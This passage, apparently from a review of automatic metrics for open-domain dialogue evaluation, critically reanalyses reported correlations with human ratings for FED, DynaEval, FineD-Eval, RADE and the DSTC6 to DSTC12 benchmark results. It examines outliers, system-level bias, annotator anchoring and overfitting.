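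The metric needs no reference response and no training on human ratings, although Mehri and Eskenazi adjusted the remarks slightly using ten of the 124 conversations. They warn that a chatbot could score highly by producing responses that prompt particular remarks.

### Correlations of 0.209 and 0.443

Mehri and Eskenazi tested four versions of DialoGPT. Scores from the best one had a Spearman correlation of 0.209 with the overall ratings of responses (95% interval about 0.11 to 0.31) and 0.443 with those of conversations (about 0.28 to 0.58). This was also the version they had used to adjust the remarks. Scores from the other three had correlations of 0.09 to 0.12 for responses and 0.36 to 0.40 for conversations.

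FED's correlation with human ratings varied widely between qualities. For responses, the best version's correlation was 0.41 for interest but only 0.11 for understandability. For conversations, it was 0.48 for topic depth and 0.12 for consistency. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute this to the Reddit training data, where posts vary a lot in interest but are mostly understandable, and replies rarely mention inconsistencies. The correlation for relevance was also low, at 0.15. In a regression on the human ratings, relevance contributed more than any other quality to the overall rating of a response, which helps explain why the metric's correlation with that rating was only 0.209.

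When Yeh, Mehri and Eskenazi reran FED for their 2021 comparison of 23 metrics, they obtained lower correlations than the original study, with Spearman values of 0.095 for responses and 0.320 for conversations. The figure for responses is close to those of the three weaker versions in the original study.

Ghazarian and colleagues tested FED on another set of rated responses, ConTurE, and found that its scores had a correlation of about 0.10 with human ratings. In one conversation, a chatbot asked whether the user liked horses. The user said no, and the chatbot replied "no, not really. you?" as if it had been asked the question. Human raters gave this reply the lowest score, but its FED score of 4.39 was the highest in the dataset. Ghazarian and colleagues built a metric on a similar idea but trained it on the sentiment of users' actual next messages. Its correlation with human ratings on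 the same responses was 0.34.

The FED metric's higher correlation for conversations may reflect the larger differences between the three systems' conversation ratings, rather than greater accuracy on conversations than on responses. The averages in the table above give a variance between systems of 0.40 for conversations and 0.03 for responses. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, a rule that gives every item the average rating of its system would have a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the conversation ratings and 0.17 with the response ratings. A metric that can only distinguish a human partner from Mitsuku will therefore do well on conversations and gain little on responses.

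### Metrics built for whole conversations

A metric that scores one response at a time must combine its scores to rate a conversation. *DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a metric that processes the conversation as a whole. The metric represents each utterance as a point in a network whose links record who spoke and in what order. A neural network updates the numbers that represent each utterance using those of nearby utterances, then averages them across utterances and converts the average into a single score.

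The researchers trained it on conversations between people and damaged copies of them. For some copies, they replaced one utterance with one from another conversation. For others, they shuffled one speaker's utterances. With $s$ for the score of the original and $\bar{s}$ for that of the copy, training reduced

$$\max(0,\;1-(s-\bar{s}))$$

which is zero once the original scores at least one point higher than the copy. Training required no human ratings.

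Three studies have compared such metrics with metrics for single responses on FED's conversation ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations with overall quality.

| Metric | Built for | Yeh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | Responses | −0.28 | | −0.28 |
| USR | Responses | 0.06 | 0.29 | |
| USL-H | Responses | 0.15 | | 0.24 |
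| D-score | Responses | | | 0.38 |
| FED | Both | 0.32 | 0.44 | |
| DynaEval | Both | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| DEAM | Conversations | | | 0.55 |
| FineD-Eval | Conversations | | | 0.65 to 0.66 |

With 124 conversations, a correlation below about 0.18 is not significant at the 5% level. The metrics for whole conversations clearly did better as a group, but some of the differences are small. In the 2021 DynaEval study, DynaEval's correlation of 0.48 is not significantly higher than the FED metric's 0.44. Williams' test gives a *t* of 0.5 if the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.5, and 1.1 if they correlate at 0.9.

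USR's correlation depended heavily on how the researchers combined its response scores into one score for the conversation. In the DynaEval study, it was 0.29 when they averaged the scores, 0.21 when they multiplied them, 0.17 when they added them and 0.09 when they took the highest. They reported the best of the four results for each response metric, which favoured DynaEval's competitors. They didn't try taking the lowest score, the rule preferred in *Soda-Eval*.

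DynaEval's success may be partly due to the make-up of the FED data. It learned to give high scores to conversations between people, which are about a third of the FED conversations and have the highest ratings. Recognising them would raise its correlation with the human ratings even if it couldn't tell a good Meena conversation from a bad one.

FineD-Eval combines separate scores for coherence, likeability and topic depth. Its training pairs also come from conversations between people, which the researchers automatically sorted into better and worse examples of each quality. For likeability, they preferred conversations with few contradictions between neighbouring utterances. For topic depth, they preferred those in which few utterances implied one another, since dull exchanges tend to repeat the same content. One version averages the outputs of three separate models, and the other is a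 single model trained on all three tasks.

FineD-Eval's correlation of about 0.65 has a similar weakness to USR's results on its own data. The researchers chose the metric's three qualities because they correlated strongly with overall quality in the FED ratings. On DSTC9, a larger set of rated conversations, the metric's correlation fell to 0.23, compared with 0.20 for the response metric USL-H.

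### Averaging people's own turn ratings

Response metrics might rate whole conversations inaccurately because averaging discards something important, or because their scores for single responses are inaccurate. Averaging human turn ratings can help separate these explanations, since it shows how well averaging works when the turn scores are good.

ConTurE adds turn ratings to 119 conversations from DSTC9, whose organisers had already collected ratings of the whole conversations. Ghazarian and colleagues had three new crowd workers rate every chatbot response as 0, 1 or 2 and used the majority rating, settling ties with a score from one of the researchers. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

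The average turn rating had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the overall rating of the conversation. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is about 0.29 to 0.58. The Pearson correlation was 0.42 for likeability but only 0.23 for diversity and 0.20 for inquisitiveness, which depend more on the conversation as a whole.

Different people rated the turns and the conversations, and errors in both sets of ratings lower the correlation. If both sets had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation without rating error would be 0.45/0.8, or about 0.56. That is close to the 0.50 that Ghazarian and colleagues found for the spoken Alexa conversations, when the same annotators rated both turns and conversations.

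Averaging turn scores therefore loses information, but poor turn scores seem to be the larger problem for response metrics. Human turn ratings predicted the overall ratings of the DSTC9 conversations in ConTurE about twice as well as FineD-Eval predicted overall ratings in the full DSTC9 set, even though FineD-Eval takes the whole conversation as input. The comparison is rough because ConTurE covers only 119 of the 2,200 conversations.

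Mehri and Eskenazi compared the response ratings with the conversation ratings only through the averages for each system. The FED data would allow a more direct test, because for each conversation the same five workers rated three responses and the conversation as a whole. Correlating the two kinds of rating separately within the Meena, Mitsuku and human conversations would show whether better-rated responses go with better-rated conversations when the system stays the same.

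## Twenty-three metrics compared on ten datasets

Researchers who propose a metric usually choose the ratings they test it on. Yeh and colleagues tested 23 metrics against the same ten sets of human ratings. They used each metric's released model where one existed and trained models for three others on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

| Ratings | Rated items | Systems | Levels reported |
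|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticEval, DailyDialog | 200 | | Turn |
| USR, PersonaChat | 240 | 4 | Turn, system |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 300 | 5 | Turn, system |
| GRADE, DailyDialog | 300 | 2 | Turn, system |
| GRADE, EmpatheticDialogue | 300 | 2 | Turn, system |
| FED | 500 | 2, plus people | Turn, dialogue |
| GRADE, ConvAI2 | 600 | 4 | Turn, system |
| PredictiveEngage, DailyDialog | 600 | | Turn |
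| DSTC9 | 2,200 | 11 | Dialogue, system |
| DSTC6 | 40,000 | 20 | Turn, system |

No dataset has results at all three levels. Four lack reference responses, so metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore could not score them.

The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC) is a series of research competitions. Yeh and colleagues (2021) list 11 systems for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, but the organisers reported the reverse. Hori and Hori (2017), in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6*, evaluated 19 submissions and a baseline. Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, evaluated nine submissions and two baselines. The significance marks in Yeh and colleagues' results also fit 20 systems for DSTC6 and 11 for DSTC9. For example, they mark a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.487 on DSTC6 as significant, but with 11 systems the threshold would be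 about 0.60.

### Two systems allow only two results

The metric GRADE uses a graph of related concepts to score how naturally a reply's topics follow from the conversation. In two of the three datasets from its creators, the responses come from only two systems, one that writes replies and one that selects existing ones. The system-level correlation on these two datasets is therefore +1 if a metric ranks the systems in the same order as the raters and −1 if it ranks them in the opposite order.

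On DailyDialog, 9 metrics scored +1 and 13 scored −1. On EmpatheticDialogue, 19 scored +1 and 3 scored −1. Eight metrics ranked the better system higher on both datasets, whereas coin flips would have produced five or six. One of the eight was ADEM, whose turn-level correlations on these datasets were close to zero. GRADE itself scored −1 on DailyDialog, although it had the second-highest turn-level Pearson correlation there, at 0.28.

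The results table marks these Pearson correlations as not significant but leaves the Spearman correlations unmarked, which according to its key means p < 0.05. The Spearman correlations cannot be significant, because a metric that ranked two systems at random would also always score +1 or −1.

The third GRADE dataset, ConvAI2, has four systems, and four metrics ranked them in the same order as the human ratings. Even a perfect ranking of four systems has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.08. DynaEval ranked them in the reverse order, despite a small positive correlation of 0.13 with the human ratings over the 600 responses.

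### One very poor system in DSTC6

The DSTC6 systems played customer-service agents on Twitter. All 20 systems responded to the same 2,000 conversations, and ten crowd workers rated each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for five metrics. Deep AM-FM compares a response with the reference in meaning and fluency. BERT-RUBER is a version of RUBER that uses the language model BERT, and DEB is a version of BERT trained to tell relevant replies from misleading irrelevant ones.

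| Metric | Turn, Pearson | Turn, Spearman | System, Pearson | System, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.369 | 0.337 | 0.671 | 0.265 |
| Deep AM-FM | 0.326 | 0.295 | 0.817 | 0.674 |
| DEB | 0.211 | 0.214 | −0.261 | 0.492 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.204 | 0.217 | 0.825 | 0.093 |
| GRADE | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.784 | 0.611 |

BERTScore has the highest turn-level correlation of the metrics, but GRADE ranks the systems better. Yeh and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that metrics based on word overlap may struggle to assess whole systems. With 40,000 responses, the turn-level difference is far too large to be due to chance. The system-level difference is less certain. By Williams' test, GRADE's Spearman correlation of 0.611 over 20 systems differs significantly from BERTScore's 0.265 only if the two metrics' system scores correlate with each other at more than about 0.6.

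Yeh and colleagues also wrote that metrics with higher turn-level correlations generally have higher system-level correlations. Their DSTC6 results don't support this for rank correlations. Across the 22 metrics with both figures, the turn-level and system-level results have a Spearman correlation of −0.01.

BERT-RUBER has the highest system-level Pearson correlation of any metric, 0.825, but its Spearman correlation is almost zero. This may be because one system's human ratings averaged 2.99, while the other 19 systems averaged between 3.31 and 3.54. Mathur and colleagues recommend measuring each system's distance from the median, in units based on the median distance, and treating any system more than 2.5 units away as an outlier. The lowest-rated DSTC6 system is an outlier by this test, at 5.7 units below the median, while the next lowest is 1.7 units below.

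The outlier accounts for three-quarters of the variation in the systems' human averages. A rule that scored the outlier 0 and every other system 1 would have a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the human averages, higher than any of the 23 metrics. A metric that ranked the outlier last and the other systems at random would have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.14, close to BERT-RUBER's.

The comparison does not include BERT-RUBER's average score for each system, but Hori and Hori published these averages for several older metrics. The embedding-average metric shows the same pattern, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77 and a Spearman correlation of 0.08. Without the outlier, the Pearson correlation is −0.10.

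The outlier had the opposite effect on BLEU-4's correlation, because BLEU-4 gave the worst system the highest score. In Hori and Hori's results, BLEU-4 has a Pearson correlation of −0.51 with the human averages over all 20 systems and 0.19 without the worst one. A similar mistake could explain why DEB has a negative Pearson correlation but a positive Spearman correlation.

The Spearman correlations are also less reliable here because eight of the systems have human averages within 0.025 points of one another. Many of the 20 systems are similar, too, since three teams submitted five each, often variants of the same neural network. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023), whose dataset was built from 1,750 systems, likewise reports lower correlations among the top systems than among all of them.

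### From 0.14 to 0.90 on DSTC9

For DSTC9, volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements chatted with 11 systems. Three crowd workers then rated each of 2,200 conversations, 200 per system. The metrics' correlations with the overall ratings were much higher when calculated across systems than across single conversations.

| Metric | Dialogue, Pearson | Dialogue, Spearman | System, Pearson | System, Spearman |
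|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowScore | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.907 | 0.900 |
| PredictiveEngage | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.809 | 0.664 |
| USL-H | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.566 | 0.755 |
| DynaEval | 0.093 | 0.101 | 0.652 | 0.727 |
| GRADE | −0.078 | −0.070 | −0.674 | −0.482 |

FlowScore comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Conversations Are Not Flat*. They trained a language model on Reddit conversations to predict how the next utterance would change the model's numerical summary of the conversation. If $\mathbf{I}'_k$ is the predicted change and $\mathbf{I}_k$ the actual one, an utterance's score is

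$$s_k=\cos(\mathbf{I}'_k,\mathbf{I}_k)\times\frac{\min(\lVert\mathbf{I}'_k\rVert,\lVert\mathbf{I}_k\rVert)}{\max(\lVert\mathbf{I}'_k\rVert,\lVert\mathbf{I}_k\rVert)}$$

The first factor compares the directions of the two changes and the second compares their sizes. FlowScore combines these scores over all the chatbot's utterances, so a chatbot scores well if its utterances change the conversation in the ways the model predicts.

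Outliers don't explain the system-level result. Without the two lowest-rated systems, the Pearson correlation is still 0.86. With all 11 systems, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.98, so the relationship could be weaker than measured, but the interval excludes zero.

The average number of turns that users spent with each system, a much simpler measure, did slightly better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the human ratings. Mehri, Feng and colleagues attribute this to volunteers leaving when they lose interest. Conversation length would be useless where researchers fix the number of turns or pay people to continue.

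The FED metric's results on DSTC9 show how unstable a ranking of 11 systems can be. Its system-level Spearman correlation was 0.39 in the 2021 comparison, 0.49 in the organisers' report and 0.56 in Li and colleagues' study. The last two figures differ because one pair of systems switched order. The organisers' run scored the pair 4.79 and 4.80, while Li and colleagues' run scored them 4.82 and 4.80.

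In a separate DSTC9 contest, 33 systems responded to fixed contexts from Topical-Chat. USR's system-level Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.35, although its creators had reported 1.0 over five systems on Topical-Chat. METEOR and BERTScore reached 0.23 and 0.22. But 31 of the 33 systems had average human ratings between 4.03 and 4.28, each based on 100 responses. If response ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, each average has a standard error of 0.08, so part of the human ranking is noise that no metric could predict.

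### Averaging removes noise but keeps bias

Yeh and colleagues suggest that system-level correlations can be higher because averaging a system's scores reduces noise, but this is only part of the explanation. If someone shuffled the 2,200 DSTC9 conversations into 11 random groups of 200 and averaged the human ratings and FlowScore results in each, the expected correlation between the averages would still be about 0.15. Averaging over random groups shrinks the related and unrelated parts of the scores equally.

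The correlation rises only when the groups are systems, because systems differ consistently in both human ratings and metric scores. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations. The 11 systems' average human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.17. If the ratings of single conversations have a standard deviation of 0.8, a rule that gave every conversation its system's average rating would have a dialogue-level correlation of only 0.21 but a system-level correlation of 1. FlowScore's rise from 0.15 to 0.91 is what one would expect from a metric that distinguishes these systems well but does little to distinguish better from worse conversations by the same system.

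The same averaging moved GRADE's correlation with human ratings from −0.08 to −0.67. GRADE tended to give higher scores to the systems that people liked less, which variation in the unaveraged scores had hidden. One possible cause is conversation length. The two best systems had conversations of 12 to 13 turns, while the worst averaged under 6, and GRADE becomes less accurate as conversations get longer. If its scores also fall with length, systems that keep users interested would score lower.

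A consistent bias can make a metric more likely to rank two systems wrongly as the number of responses grows. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.2 points, but a metric underrates A by 0.3 points relative to B, so it scores A 0.1 points lower on average. If the difference between the scores of two single responses has a standard deviation of 2 points, the metric scores B higher in 52% of single comparisons. B's average score is higher 76% of the time with 200 responses from each system, and 99% of the time with 2,000.

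In translation and summarisation, bias causes most of the errors metrics make when ranking systems. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* found that BLEU put 14.1% of pairs of translation systems in the wrong order, and attributed 12.7 percentage points of this to bias. For ROUGE on summaries, the error was 29.6%, of which bias accounted for 29.4 points. *Favi-Score* (2024) reports that the strength of a metric's bias varies from system to system, which can change their ranking. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) proposes converting metric scores to the human rating scale, estimating how far the metric misjudges each translation system, and reporting the range of these errors.

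Newer metrics have the same problem. According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), all the automatic metrics in the DSTC12 competition favoured the language model Mistral, but people ranked it significantly lower.

A metric's bias also depends on which systems it scores. GRADE had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.61 on DSTC6 and −0.48 on DSTC9. PredictiveEngage, which estimates how engaging a response is, had −0.41 on DSTC6 and 0.66 on DSTC9. A developer who compared the two metrics on only one of these datasets would choose the one that did worse on the other.

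### Metrics do best on data like their own

Most metrics did best on the datasets their creators had tested them on, or on similar ones. The table compares turn-level Spearman correlations.

| Metric | Familiar data | Correlation | Other data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticEval | Its own DailyDialog ratings | 0.76 | USR, Topical-Chat | −0.12 |
| GRADE | Its own ConvAI2 ratings | 0.57 | DSTC6 | 0.12 |
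| USR | Its own Topical-Chat ratings | 0.42 | GRADE, DailyDialog | 0.06 |
| Deep AM-FM | DSTC6 (trained on Twitter) | 0.30 | GRADE, DailyDialog | 0.02 |

Yeh and colleagues offer three explanations. A metric may have been trained on the same kind of conversation, or its creators may have designed it around features of the dataset or tuned its settings on the ratings. In their 2022 workshop report, Mehri and colleagues concluded that researchers may often over-optimise for their target datasets without meaning to.

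Some of the difference arises because some datasets' ratings are easier to predict than others. On the HolisticEval ratings, GRADE, DEB and USR also reached between 0.65 and 0.70, so HolisticEval's advantage was much smaller than it appears in the table. Metrics didn't always rank first on familiar data either, as DEB beat GRADE on two of GRADE's three datasets.

FlowScore is a similar case. Li and colleagues first tested it on the same 2,200 DSTC9 conversations, so the correlation of 0.90 in the 2021 comparison repeats their result without testing the metric on new data. On FED's conversation ratings, its Spearman correlation was −0.003.

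### Hidden test data in DSTC10

*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of the next competition, DSTC10. Nine teams developed metrics using 14 public datasets, including those from USR, GRADE and FED. They could tune their metrics on the human ratings but not train on them directly. The organisers then scored the metrics on five hidden datasets, whose ratings the teams had not seen.

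Team 7's results show why hidden data matters. Its average correlation on the public datasets was 52.15%, 13 points ahead of the next team, and it came first on 11 of the 14. On the hidden datasets its average was 2.30%, the lowest of all. Overfitting or an error in the submitted scores could have caused the fall, but the organisers give no specific cause.

Each team submitted one score per response. Three of the hidden datasets had ratings of one quality, and the other two had ratings of four: appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. The organisers calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and each set of ratings across all the responses in the dataset, then averaged the 11 correlations.

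Team 5, from the Chinese company Meituan, won with 29.63%, ahead of Team 8 with 28.19% and Team 1 with 27.81%. The winners' own paper, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MME-CRS*, gives their best submission 31.04% and their other four between 29.61% and 29.96%. Their metric combines seven automatic scores for fluency, relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. To predict a given quality, each score gets the weight

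$$w_k=\frac{\rho_k^{\,2}}{\sum_j \rho_j^{\,2}}$$

where $\rho_k$ is its correlation with human ratings of that quality in a public dataset, or zero if the correlation is negative. The researchers then averaged the weights over the public datasets. A score that correlates at 0.4 therefore gets four times the weight of one that correlates at 0.2. Removing the relevance and topic scores together cut the result from 31.04% to 11.07%, so the metric depended mainly on whether a response fitted its context.

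Correlations differed widely between qualities, which the average does not show. The winning metric's correlations ranged from 54.76% for relevance on one dataset to 8.96% for grammar on another, where the organisers' baseline reached 16.84%. A single score per response cannot match human ratings of all four qualities, because people rate them differently.

The average also gives some datasets more weight than others. The two datasets with four qualities supply 8 of the 11 correlations, or 73% of the weight. If each dataset counted equally, Team 1 would win with 30.56%, ahead of Team 5 with 28.49%. The winners would also lose first place under equal weighting on the figures in their own paper, by 29.95% to 29.52%.

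A high correlation also means different things on different hidden datasets. The two largest mix responses from chatbots of very different quality with replies written by people and random utterances, so a metric can raise its correlation a lot by recognising irrelevant text. Another, JSALT, contains only replies written by people, and the winning metric's correlation on it was 11.66%. All 11 correlations are at the turn level, so they don't show which metric would rank chatbots best. *LLM-Eval* (2023), which prompts a large language model for scores, later reported an average turn-level correlation of 37.8% on the hidden data, above the best competition entry.

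*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2023) reports DSTC11's turn-level and dialogue-level results separately, and a different entry won at each level. Team 4 came first on English responses and the robustness task with an average correlation of 0.49, while the organisers' baseline came fourth with 0.34. On whole conversations, the baseline came first with 0.48 and Team 4 second with 0.30.

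DSTC12 averaged the absolute values of the correlations because some teams might have scored certain qualities in reverse. Under that rule, a metric that consistently gives the worst conversations the highest scores gets as much credit as one that ranks them correctly.

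## RADE, which was validated on single responses only

*RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a metric trained on part of a large collection of rated responses that the organisers of DSTC10 made public. RADE, short for "reference-assisted dialogue evaluation", takes as input a conversation, a human-written reference response and the chatbot's response, called the candidate. It is trained to judge how well each response fits the conversation, whereas BLEU and BERTScore reward a candidate for resembling the reference. With RADE, a candidate can therefore differ completely from the reference and still score higher.

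### From three texts to two scores

RADE joins the context, the reference and the candidate into one sequence, with separators between them. It is built on BART, a language model whose encoder represents each word as a list of numbers and whose decoder writes text. Each list depends on the whole sequence, so the representation of the candidate also reflects the reference. RADE condenses these lists into one, from which a small neural network predicts two scores, $\hat s_h$ for the reference and $\hat s_a$ for the candidate. People have already scored the reference, but RADE isn't given that score and has to predict it.

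RADE is also trained to generate responses. The same encoder reads the context alone, and the decoder generates the reference word by word. This task adds a loss of $-\ln P(r_h \mid c)$, where $c$ is the context and $r_h$ is the reference. The loss is small when the model assigns the reference a high probability. Shi and colleagues intended the task to address the one-to-many problem by teaching the encoder which responses suit a context. But each context has only one reference, so RADE can learn about the range of good responses only from the references for similar contexts.

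A ranking loss compares the two predicted scores. With $s_h$ and $s_a$ for the human scores, it is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \begin{cases} \ln\left(1+e^{\hat s_h-\hat s_a}\right) & \text{if } s_a > s_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose annotators gave the reference 3 and the candidate 4, but RADE predicts 3.5 and 3. The ranking loss is ln(1 + e^0.5), or 0.97. It would fall to 0.31 if RADE predicted the annotators' scores exactly. If the annotators had preferred the reference, the ranking loss would be zero whatever RADE predicted. The ranking loss therefore corrects RADE for underrating a candidate that annotators preferred to the reference, but not for overrating a candidate they scored below it.

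Training has two stages. In the first, RADE learns from 54,438 rated responses, 62% of them from the DSTC6 Twitter data. These references have no human scores, so the loss consists of the squared error of the candidate's score and the generation loss. In the second stage, RADE trains on new data in which both responses have scores, and the loss becomes

$$L = (\hat s_a-s_a)^2+(\hat s_h-s_h)^2-\ln P(r_h\mid c)+L_{\text{rank}}$$

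### Ten thousand candidates rated against a reference

For the second stage, Shi and colleagues collected 10,112 examples in three domains: casual chat, conversations about emotional situations and conversations between assigned characters. Each example contains one chatbot response.

| | Chitchat | Empathetic dialogue | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated candidates | 2,090 | 4,022 | 4,000 |
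| Candidates in the test set | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Candidates from each system | DialoGPT 1,278, BlenderBot 812 | KEMP 3,014, EmpDG 535, MIME 242, MoEL 231 | PersonaGPT 3,000, BlenderBot 500, DialoGPT 500 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.533 |

Shi and colleagues name only BlenderBot and PersonaGPT in their description of the PersonaChat data, but their counts add up to 4,000 only if DialoGPT is included.

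Forty annotators rated the candidates from 1 to 5 on relevance, engagingness, fluency and one quality specific to the domain, such as awareness of the user's emotions. At least three annotators rated each candidate. The overall score weights the four ratings according to a survey of 20 experts and 80 users, although a table note describes it as a plain mean.

The annotators saw the reference response and its score when they rated each candidate. They were told to score the candidate higher than the reference if it was better, lower if it was worse and the same if it was equally good. They could also revise the reference's score if it seemed wrong. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user looks forward to a friend's surprise fortieth birthday party. The reference is a question about what the user has planned, and the candidate is "That is great. Do you have any other day?" The annotators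 gave the candidate an average score of 2.98, and RADE predicted 2.64.

### What the anchor does to the ratings

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that people find it easier to choose the better of two conversations than to score one, because scoring requires them to keep a consistent standard across items. A scored reference gives every annotator the same standard for a given context. However, in *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), Li, Weston and Roller list comparing single responses as one of the two most common human tests of chatbots. They consider both tests seriously flawed and propose comparing whole conversations instead.

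Anchoring also changes what the score means. A mediocre candidate must score below 4 when compared with a better reference that scored 4, and above 2 when compared with a worse one that scored 2. The same response in the same context can therefore receive different ratings depending on which human reply was the reference. If the reference scored 5, even a better candidate cannot score higher.

This gives RADE an advantage over reference-free metrics. Its input includes the reference that the annotators used, so it can predict the part of a rating that comes from comparing the response with that reference. For a reference-free metric, that part is noise. RADE's higher correlation is useful to a developer who has references and wants comparative ratings, but it doesn't show that RADE measures response quality better.

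RADE might even predict a candidate's rating without evaluating the candidate. The rating $s_a$ equals the reference's score $s_h$ plus a difference $d$. If $d$ is unrelated to $s_h$ and the reference scores account for a quarter of the variance in $s_a$, a program that predicted $s_h$ perfectly but did not use the candidate would correlate with the ratings at √0.25 = 0.5. The second training stage trains RADE to predict $s_h$. Any benefit from this depends on how widely the reference scores varied. Shi and colleagues gave references a fixed score or took one from existing data. If every reference had the same score, RADE could not have predicted differences in ratings this way.

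The shared anchor may also have raised agreement, because all the annotators started from the same number. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was similar in all three domains. It treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so the correlation between two annotators was probably higher than the kappa. Even if that correlation was only 0.55, a metric could reach a correlation of about 0.89 with the average of three annotators' ratings.

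### Results before and after in-domain training

The table shows pooled turn-level Pearson correlations on the three test sets. QuantiDCE, like GRADE, is a reference-free metric that scores coherence.

| Metric | Chitchat | Empathetic dialogue | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADE, first stage only | 0.472 | 0.650 | 0.386 |
| RADE, both stages | 0.601 | 0.863 | 0.470 |
| RADE without the ranking loss | 0.503 | 0.773 | 0.406 |
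| RADE without the generation task | 0.451 | 0.751 | 0.387 |
| BART with a simple scoring network | 0.431 | 0.412 | 0.310 |
| GRADE, as released | 0.491 | 0.549 | −0.031 |
| GRADE, trained on the new ratings | 0.413 | 0.430 | −0.013 |
| QuantiDCE, as released | 0.348 | 0.498 | 0.162 |
| QuantiDCE, trained on the new ratings | 0.458 | 0.589 | 0.278 |

RADE's 95% confidence intervals after both stages are about 0.52 to 0.67 for chitchat, 0.84 to 0.88 for empathetic dialogue, and 0.40 to 0.54 for PersonaChat. The test sets are large enough that sampling error explains little of RADE's lead.

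In-domain training raised the correlation in every domain and required few examples. On empathetic dialogue, RADE reached a correlation of 0.807 with 1,200 examples and 0.837 with 2,400. Without the generation task, the fully trained model did no better on chitchat and PersonaChat than RADE did after only the first stage of training.

Shi and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing one loss, but did not train a version of RADE that reads only the context and the candidate. Their results therefore don't show how much the reference contributes. Comparing RADE with the simple BART scorer, which learned from the same human ratings, doesn't show this either, because the two models differ in several ways.

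Retraining the competing metrics was meant to make the comparison fairer. It improved QuantiDCE in all three domains, but QuantiDCE still scored below RADE. GRADE got worse on chitchat and on empathetic dialogue, where its correlation fell from 0.549 to 0.430 even though it was retrained on ratings from that domain. The training procedure probably didn't suit GRADE, so its released version is the better baseline. That version slightly outperformed first-stage RADE on chitchat, with a correlation of 0.491 compared with 0.472.

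### Why the 0.863 is hard to interpret

The correlation for empathetic dialogue is close to the ceiling and far higher than those for the other two domains. Differences in annotator agreement or in the spread of the ratings cannot explain the gap. The kappas are nearly equal, and the standard deviation of the ratings, calculated from the published distributions, is about 0.90 for empathetic dialogue and about 0.91 for PersonaChat.

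Differences between systems may be part of the explanation. KEMP, a chatbot designed to respond to emotions, supplied 75% of the empathetic candidates, and three other systems supplied the rest. If KEMP's average rating differed from that of the others by $\Delta$ points, a rule that knew only whether KEMP wrote a response would have a pooled correlation of

$$r=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25}}{0.90}\approx 0.48\,\Delta$$

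A gap of one point would give the rule a correlation of 0.48. The distribution of ratings rules out a gap of more than about 1.4 points, so the rule's correlation could not exceed about 0.69. Pooling may therefore have raised the 0.863 considerably, but recognising KEMP cannot account for all of it. If the gap were one point and RADE made the best possible use of it, RADE would still need a correlation of about 0.82 within each of the two groups of responses to reach 0.863.

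Shi and colleagues don't report the averages for each system, which would show how large the gap was. They print a scatter plot of RADE's scores against human ratings, which might have shown separate clusters. Its caption refers to empathetic dialogue, but the correlations printed on it match those for chitchat.

PersonaGPT supplies an equally large share of the PersonaChat data, and RADE's correlation there was only 0.470. An uneven mix of systems raises a pooled correlation only if the systems differ in quality and the metric's scores reflect that difference.

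Another concern is that the random split puts the same chatbots in the training and test data. RADE could learn patterns specific to KEMP or PersonaGPT from thousands of rated examples. ADEM's correlations dropped when Lowe and colleagues tested it on systems absent from its training data. Shi and colleagues ran no such test, so 0.863 is evidence only about new responses from the four systems in RADE's training data.

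### Tests on older ratings

Shi and colleagues also tested RADE on ratings that other researchers had collected. For these tests they used the model from the first training stage.

| Ratings | RADE, Pearson | RADE, Spearman | Strongest competitor by Pearson | Its Pearson | Its Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.480 | 0.466 | USR | 0.412 | 0.423 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.451 | 0.465 | USL-H | 0.495 | 0.523 |
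| GRADE, DailyDialog | 0.356 | 0.370 | DEB | 0.337 | 0.363 |

RADE's lead over USR on Topical-Chat is not clearly significant. Their correlations with human ratings are 0.480 and 0.412 over 300 responses, a difference that reaches the 5% level under Williams' test only if the two metrics correlate with each other at about 0.77 or more. On PersonaChat they are almost level, at 0.451 for RADE and 0.440 for USR.

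Shi and colleagues present these results as evidence that RADE works on unfamiliar data, since it had not trained on the USR ratings. But its training data included thousands of other rated responses to Topical-Chat and PersonaChat contexts, from the hidden test sets of DSTC10, so the USR results test it on new ratings from familiar sources. The DSTC10 organisers, Zhang and colleagues, had barred competitors from training directly on human ratings because metrics trained this way easily overfit and then do poorly in new domains. RADE was not a competition entry, so the rule did not apply to it.

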